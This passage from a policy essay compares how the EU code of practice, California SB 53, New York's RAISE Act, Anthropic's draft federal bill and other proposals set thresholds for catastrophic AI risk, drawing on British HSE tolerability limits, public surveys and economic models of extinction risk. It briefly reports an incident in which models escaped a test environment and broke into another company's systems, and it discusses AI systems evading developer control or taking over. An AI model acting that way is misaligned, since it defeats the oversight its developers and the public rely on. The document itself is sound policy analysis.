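| Anthropic's draft bill | As in California, but from fewer causes | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The court can block the model's release or use |

### Europe's risk tiers

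The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but sets no limit on how high those risks can be. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers that choose to sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

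The code's chapter on safety and security asks the developer to work through these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks from its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. Define measurable tiers for each of these risks, based on what the model can do. The developer may add estimates of risk but doesn't have to. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
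3. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a margin for error.
4. Develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Under the code's fourth step, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. If the Commission disagrees with a developer's assessment, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the Act, it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

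The developer still writes the criteria for "acceptable" risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the code's vocabulary, with a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination" and tiers for the same four risks. METR offers a template for such frameworks, drawn mainly from the code, but warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A developer could complete every section of the template and still accept a risk that most people would refuse. Because the tiers must be measurable, an outsider can more easily check which tier a model has reached, but not how likely a disaster is at that tier.

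### California and New York

The main duties in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a "catastrophic risk". According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, each must also report on a new model before release, send risk assessments to the state's emergency services office and report critical safety incidents.

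Fifty deaths make a risk catastrophic only if the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists risks from publicly accessible information among the exclusions. This exclusion works like a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, because it covers only information available from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same dangerous advice.

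California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to block a release. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face one. Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to keep them vague. The state would find it much harder to show that a company broke a promise to avoid "significant" risk than a promise never to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe.

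The 2025 bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, noted in *California's SB 53* that the New York bill also made a developer liable only if harm was a "probable consequence" of its activities. Taken literally, that standard would not cover a disaster with a 1 in 10 chance of happening.

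Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the final version, which follows California's approach much more closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Unlike California, New York gives its financial regulator what Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority." The regulator may be able to make the duties more specific without a new law.

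### Fifty deaths, with and without a frequency

HSE's criterion for a major industrial site also uses 50 deaths, with a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths, but with the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a frequency.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the attack because of the model | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average deaths a year | 6 | 0.0006 |
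| Compared with once in 5,000 years | 500 times too high | 20 times lower than the limit |
| Under SB 53 | A catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk if 1 in 100,000 is "material" |

Model A is 10,000 times as dangerous as Model B. A careful developer might treat both as catastrophic risks, while a less careful one might decide that Model B's risk is immaterial. Even for Model A, SB 53 requires the developer to assess the risk, publish its approach and follow its own framework. If that framework permits a 1 in 10 chance of such an attack, the developer can release the model. HSE's figure was meant for chemical plants and may be wrong for AI, but a limit at any frequency between the two models' risks would at least have distinguished them.

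The definition also has a sharp cutoff at 50 deaths or injuries. It would exclude a third model with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an attack that kills or injures 40 people and does little damage to property. If all 40 died, that model would cause an average of four deaths a year, more than 6,000 times as many as Model B. The definition would also exclude a model that contributed to a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents, because the law applies only to harm from a single incident. These exclusions are reasonable for a law aimed at catastrophes, provided that other laws cover smaller incidents.

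At the other extreme, an attack that kills six million people is in the same category as one that kills 60. On a frequency-number line, the larger attack would have to be far rarer to be tolerable. The word "material" in SB 53 could let a court account for some of this difference. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material depends on both its probability and its size. SB 53 does not define "material", and a court that borrowed this approach could find a 1 in 100,000 chance of six million deaths material without finding the same chance of 60 deaths material. That would be sensible, but a developer releasing a model can't know in advance how a court would rule.

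### Blocking orders in Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

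To stop the model, the Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

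Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. This omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, since a court hearing a case about an imminent catastrophe would find it hard to ignore that harm. The burden of proof is a bigger problem. If the evidence is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1 million, the Commerce Department would probably lose because of that uncertainty, and the model would stay in use.

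Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's thresholds came "directly from existing standards in California law". The numbers do, but they would have a different effect. California requires developers to assess and report on risks above 50 casualties, while Anthropic's draft would prevent the government from blocking a model below that number. Lowering the figure to 10 would make developers assess more risks under California's law and let the government block more models under the federal draft.

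The word "imminent" narrows that power further. Suppose a model will probably help some group build a biological weapon, but the group needs three years. On the day of release, the risk is foreseeable and material but not imminent. By the time it becomes imminent, the group already has its instructions, and it is too late to withhold them by blocking the model. The test suits cyberattacks better, because an attacker may need the model's help until just before the attack.

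Neely (2026), a consultant on AI governance, defended the draft's threshold in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, pointing out that a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable. A company could still be liable for an attack that killed 30 people. This is a fair reading of the threshold, but liability applies after the deaths. As Hashim describes the draft, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would leave fewer ways to act before anyone is harmed.

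Hashim did find that Anthropic's leaked draft improved on the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July. The improvements included better security rules and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Cimino acknowledged that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

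### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
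|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, block a release and issue emergency orders |

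The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so if a model's yearly risk might be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million, the developer would have to persuade the regulator before releasing it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge. Two laws with the same definition of catastrophe could therefore lead to opposite results when the evidence is poor. Under licensing, though, a regulator that can't assess a model may keep it off the market for months even if it is safe and useful.

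The SAFE AI Act would apply standards to a model both before a company deploys it internally and before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Like "imminent", "immediate" refers to how soon a harm might occur, not how probable it is. The Act's ordinary standards could still cover slower dangers, such as the three-year weapons project.

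The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The Center could also limit what goes into developing a model and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, is easier to check than a probability of disaster. It gives people more time to find problems, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable when that time runs out.

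Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, its main standards would not apply until July 2028. The emergency orders would be available almost at once and would be the bill's main protection until then.

### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have the government grade AI models by hazard level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check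 whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

The proposal has two precedents. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into categories mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the damage could spread if that material escaped. Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles and the work it does with them. Scientists can work on an open bench at the lowest level, but at the highest they wear sealed suits or work through gloves fixed into a closed cabinet.

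Both scales start from the hazard, so an official can tell that a laboratory working with Ebola virus needs the strictest precautions without estimating the chance of a leak. This is an advantage for AI, where such estimates are poor. A government scale would also apply to every company and prevent a company from moving its own threshold when a new model exceeds it, as xAI appeared to do with Grok 4.

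The comparison is weaker on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a virus has much the same properties in every laboratory that stores it, but a model's abilities depend on the tools people connect to it and on how hard testers try to bring them out. A company could also raise a model's hazard level just by giving it access to more systems. Examiners inside the company would notice this sooner than outsiders, so they may be the most important part of the proposal.

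A hazard scale also doesn't specify how well the safeguards must work. Suppose officials put two models at the highest level and both have the required filters and monitoring. If one set of safeguards fails once in 10 years and the other once in 10,000 years, the scale puts both models under the same rules unless officials also specify a failure rate. The proposal includes tighter controls for more dangerous models but no level at which a company may not build or deploy a model at all, so refusing a danger altogether would require a further rule.

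### Whether a law should name a likelihood

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the likelihood to judgement. A number in a statute is hard to change, and methods for estimating AI risk are improving. A numerical limit can also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. If a law let officials act only when the yearly chance of a catastrophe exceeded 1 in 5,000, a company could argue in court that the chance was 1 in 6,000, and no test available today could show who was right. Since the benzene case, American regulators have known how much work it can take to prove that a risk is significant before they may limit it.

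Courts are also used to applying standards stated in words rather than numbers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which has worked for decades even though the statute sets no acceptable frequency of harm. A judge doesn't need to know the probability of a disaster to ask what precautions other developers take and what one more would have cost.

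HSE's 1 in 5,000 is guidance from a regulator, so British law leaves the likelihood open much as California's does. But in Britain, a public body published a figure, explained where it came from and told its inspectors how to use it. SB 53 instead has the developer write the thresholds, and the EU code has it write the acceptance criteria. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that both American state laws require companies to explain their approach to setting catastrophic-risk thresholds. These explanations are useful, but two companies can give equally good ones while accepting risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.

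Brundage (2026), writing with researchers from many organisations, finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Britain also lacks defined risk thresholds for AI, although it has long used frequencies in industrial safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI.

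The strongest argument against numerical limits, that they could keep the government from acting, applies only if officials must prove that a limit has been exceeded before they act. A law could instead require the developer to show, before a wide release, that the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths is below a published figure. Officials could still stop a model on reasonable suspicion, without proving that it exceeded the figure. Developers may be unable to show that the most capable models meet any figure as strict as 1 in 5,000. The regulator would then have to refuse the release or publicly accept weaker evidence, whereas under SB 53 the developer can make that choice.

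## Who may set the limit, and how benefits count

Caputo and colleagues call the question of who sets risk levels an important political one, which governments were leaving to AI companies when they wrote in 2025. California's law and the EU code still let the developer decide how much risk to accept. There is an argument from consent against this arrangement:

1. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is a value judgement.
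2. People who bear a risk are entitled to a say in that judgement.
3. AI developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them.
4. Developers therefore may not set the limit alone.

### A judgement about values

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote in 1992 that final judgements about tolerability are "not matters for experts alone". It observed that two hazards with the same chance of death do not mean the same thing to everyone. People seemed more willing to tolerate the risk of electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year, than a more insidious danger such as poisoning. Better statistics would not settle that preference, and some people object to an activity on ethical grounds whatever its risk.

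The facts alone can sometimes seem to decide whether a risk is tolerable, because almost everyone already agrees on the values involved. For example, hardly anyone would want to debate a vaccine that saves thousands of lives and has a one in a billion chance of killing someone.

Values also affect the estimates. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that "objective" AI risk depends on what people choose to name, measure and address. They discuss the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An independent investigation left governance out of its scope, although it described several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident. Investigators who look mainly at the model will tend to recommend changes to the model. A developer therefore makes part of the value judgement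 when it chooses which harms to count. Risk is still not a matter of opinion, since a given model escapes from a given environment at some actual rate.

### A say or a veto

People who take a risk for their own benefit can decide for themselves. HSE's example was a woman who wants a child and learns that she has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying as a result. She will not change her mind, and nobody else needs to approve. Industrial risks are different because a decision can move danger from one group to another, or from this generation to the next. HSE concluded that society could settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes.

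Some people doubted that the public could contribute much. HSE reported that many experts considered the numbers too difficult for most people, and that others said people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all. Some of the AI specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also worried that the public lacked technical knowledge. On the scale from −2 to +2, the specialists' average rating was 0.66 for public input into thresholds, 1.04 for input from the people most affected, and 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions. However, people can know whether they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for cheaper software without being able to explain how a language model works. HSE responded that those who bear a risk are entitled to the best possible technical advice.

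The second premise would rule out far too much if "a say" meant a veto. A single objector could stop a dam that everyone else wanted for flood protection, and most technology could be blocked in the same way. A right to take part in the decision is more modest, but people who lose the vote still face a danger they rejected. This is a good reason to set a maximum individual risk that protects them however the vote goes.

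### People who have not agreed

Developers can reply to the third premise by pointing out that many of the people at risk also use their products. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has arguably accepted that the letter may contain mistakes. But they have not agreed to the chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a pathogen, and they can't avoid that risk by giving up the chatbot. People who have never used AI face it too. The benefits might lead people to accept the risk if asked, but receiving those benefits does not count as consent.

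A reply that is harder to answer is that elected governments allow AI development, and voters can replace those governments. If a legislature knowingly lets developers choose their own thresholds, as California's did, its voters have had some say. But California's legislators can't consent for people in Kenya, whom a Californian model could also harm. California's voters will also find it hard to judge the decision if no one has told them how much risk the developers accept.

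The conclusion therefore holds, but it still allows developers to be stricter than the law requires, and it doesn't imply that governments alone should decide. The specialists also opposed leaving the decision to governments alone. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), and were neutral about leaving it to governments and companies together (−0.03).

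### How Britain consulted on its nuclear limits

Britain's nuclear limits went through a public process that took about six years:

1. In 1986, after the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish a document "as a first step", so that the public, experts and Parliament could express an opinion.
2. HSE published the first version in February 1988, and the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, invited comments.
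3. The Commission published all the comments that November and promised a review.
4. Michael Barnes examined the document in public at the Hinkley Point inquiry and made observations about the standards.
5. HSE published the revised version in 1992.

The public commented on a text that officials had already written. The working group behind the revised version consisted of officials, scientists and a company chairman. HSE kept its general limit for the public when Barnes suggested a stricter one. The public was consulted, which falls short of consent. Still, anyone could read the proposed limits, the reasons for them and the objections, which is more than most AI companies offer.

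The institutions also separated general policy from individual cases. The Commission's members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, but the law barred the Commission from telling HSE what to do about any particular licence. Industry could therefore help shape the policy without deciding whether its own plants complied with it.

Some steps of a six-year process are quick, even if the whole process looks much too slow for AI, where Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy in under five months. A regulator could publish a draft limit with its reasons in weeks, and collect and publish comments within a few months. A public inquiry into each model is unrealistic because the developer might replace the model before the hearings ended. An inquiry into the limit itself every few years is much more practical, since the number of deaths people will tolerate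 at a given frequency doesn't change with each new model.

HSE divided its own work similarly. The tolerability document explained the overall standards, and a separate set of safety assessment principles gave inspectors the details, which HSE expected to develop for new reactor designs. For AI, the tests and capability thresholds would belong in a document like the second.

Britain also had more time. HSE made its revision when nobody was about to propose a new reactor design, whereas AI developers would keep releasing models during an inquiry. The regulator would need to set an interim limit with little consultation, which the inquiry could later correct.

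### What people say they would accept

Surveys are a quicker way to consult people, if they ask how much risk people would tolerate and not just how likely they think a disaster is. Two people who both refuse any risk above 1% may still disagree about whether AI meets that limit.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that did ask about tolerance. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, summarises the questions without quoting them.

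| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How safe AI systems should be | 94% expect them to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| A 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |

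The answer about aviation is the least informative. Few people would tell a researcher that AI should be less safe than flying, and it isn't clear what the AI equivalent of one flight would be. Respondents who supported the 10-year delay preferred a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but that doesn't show they would accept 0.5%. The last question comes closest to measuring a limit. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk over a century even with enormous benefits, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that risk is about equal to HSE's individual limit for the public.

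Noetel's figure of 4,000 depends on both how much risk the public tolerates and how likely a catastrophe is. He compares the safety of aviation, which he says kills about 150 people a year, with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. An AI toll 4,000 times as high would average 600,000 deaths a year, but that average covers many possible futures with no catastrophe and a few in which vast numbers die. If the forecasters are wrong, the gap changes even though the public's standard stays the same.

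Most other surveys don't measure how much risk people would accept. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It reported that two-thirds estimated at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers 1,007 likely American voters, polled on 10 and 11 June. A majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation, but this doesn't show how safe they wanted deployment to be.

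Experts have also said more about how likely harm is than about how much risk to tolerate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of different severities of harm over five years, and 214 completed all three rounds. The specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported an upper threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25), a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91) and the ALARP principle in between (0.90), which is the structure of the British framework without its numerical limits. They were neutral about deriving the limits from everyday risks such as driving (−0.02).

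A researcher may estimate a high risk without being willing to accept it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Researchers who keep building AI despite such an estimate may think the benefits justify the risk, or that somebody else would build it anyway.

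A better survey would tell people the risk, the period and the benefit together and ask for their reasons. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) did some of this for a much smaller danger. Respondents read a scenario about using AI in legal disputes, rated its risks and explained why they would or wouldn't accept them.

### Growth against extinction

Economists ask how much risk the benefits are worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary ruler who wants the best for everyone, would tolerate in return for faster growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024).

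Suppose that while people use advanced AI, their consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year brings a 1% chance of human extinction. They can stop whenever they like, keep the level of consumption they have reached and face no further risk. If they stop after T years, their expected welfare is:

e^(−0.01T) × u(c)

The first part is the chance that humanity survives for T years, and u(c) is the welfare of a person who consumes an amount c. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as growth adds more to expected welfare than the risk of extinction takes away. People should stop when:

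u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Here u′(c) is the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. The left side is therefore the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, the left side starts at 6 and people should begin using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the left side rises towards 10.

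How long this takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma).

| Welfare added by each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the previous doubling (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
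| A quarter as much as the previous doubling (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

A modest change in γ lowers the chance of extinction from one in three to less than one in twenty. But γ affects only when people should stop. With these numbers, they should start whenever the yearly risk is below about 1.7% (10% ÷ 6), around 170 times HSE's individual limit for the public.

Jones also considered AI that lengthens lives, which makes γ much less important because people are then risking years of life to gain more of them. If people did not age and had a 1% chance of dying each year, they would live another 100 years on average. If AI halved that chance, they would live another 200. They could then accept a single 50% chance of extinction at the start without lowering their average remaining lifespan. If they value each future year 1% less than the one before, the extinction risk they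 could accept falls to 25%.

Counting future generations leaves the table unchanged if every later generation shares the higher consumption, because it adds equally to what people can gain and lose. But it greatly weakens the case for accepting a 25% or 50% risk in exchange for longer lives. If the Earth supports roughly the same number of people at any one time, longer lives mean fewer births and add little to the total years lived, whereas extinction removes all the years to come.

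Counting future generations also makes delay easier to justify. If humanity could last another million years and each year counts equally, postponing the benefits of AI by ten years loses at most 1 part in 100,000 of the total. The delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. The 10-year delay in the Australian survey would reduce catastrophic risk by 4.5 percentage points, which is 4,500 times that threshold.

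### Risks that no benefit justifies

All three rows of the table have a yearly risk of 1%, which is 100 times HSE's upper limit for an individual member of the public. Under HSE's rule, benefits cannot justify a risk above that limit, so all three fail regardless of growth.

The two approaches differ on what can compensate for a death. In the first row of the table, the survivors' wealth outweighs a one in three chance that everyone dies, but nobody receives that wealth if everyone dies. The planner also makes the choice for everyone, including people who would have refused.

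Many Australians evidently do not think like the planner. Someone with 40 years left to live who was offered 20 more, and wanted only to maximize their own life expectancy, should accept a risk of death of up to 33%, but half of the respondents refused a 1% risk. They may have been thinking of their children, doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, objected to gambling with other people's lives, or simply not done the arithmetic. The survey doesn't show which of these reasons applied, and only the last would justify discounting their answer.

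An absolute limit on risk is easiest to defend when the benefit given up is wealth, and harder to defend to a patient with an incurable disease that AI might cure. That patient hasn't agreed to wait, just as healthy people haven't agreed to the risk. If refusing to use AI would certainly lead to more deaths than using it, a limit set without regard to those deaths would be difficult to justify even to the people it was meant to protect.

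Nobody is close to showing that a model's benefits justify an exception to the limit. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count alongside risks but say that they remain difficult to estimate. The relevant benefits are also smaller than developers' promises suggest, because they include only what people could not get more safely. If a dangerous model could find a cure, but a specialised program could find it too, or a general model could find it five years later with far less risk, the cure does not justify deploying the dangerous model today. A developer that wants an exception should have to show that no safer route exists, and somebody who does not profit from the exception should judge the evidence.

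### Utilitarian reasoning at AI companies

Jones's planner adds up people's welfare, as utilitarians do, so the risk the planner would accept can depend on whose welfare counts. Suppose AI systems could feel, would survive human extinction and would eventually have 99% of all welfare. Human extinction would then destroy only 1% of the total, and the planner would accept up to a hundred times as much risk of it for the same benefit.

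Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, attacked this kind of reasoning in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). His target is total utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the largest sum of wellbeing, regardless of who enjoys it. He argues that if AI systems could experience more pleasure than people from the same resources, the theory would favour giving the resources to the AI systems, even at humanity's expense. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest.

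Hendrycks believes that many influential people at AI companies hold such views. He quotes an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The estimate is Critch's own and not a poll result. Hendrycks also points to personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Such ties are weak evidence of how anyone would act.

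He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between human survival and a chance of far greater wellbeing. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarians who expect AI to make better decisions are still tempted to release a system that could take over.

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion thread for effective altruists, opens with a post that calls the essay well-informed and urges the movement to prepare an answer. Utilitarians can answer that a system that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it had, which might make nobody happy, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent it. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel, or whether they would suffer if they could. A theory also isn't wrong just because most people dislike its conclusions, since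 impartial concern for everyone's welfare would once have required slave owners to free their slaves. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of people we are more closely connected to. That fits how parents feel about their children, but it could also excuse indifference to foreigners.

These replies answer the charge that utilitarians should welcome extinction, but someone at a company could still sincerely conclude that a gamble with everyone's lives is worth taking, and take it without asking. A person who wanted profit or to beat a rival country could make the same decision without any interest in utilitarianism. Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the government might block utilitarians' influence inside the companies. Officials would then have to judge employees by their philosophy, which would be hard to do fairly.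 A public limit on risk would apply to a developer whatever its staff believed.
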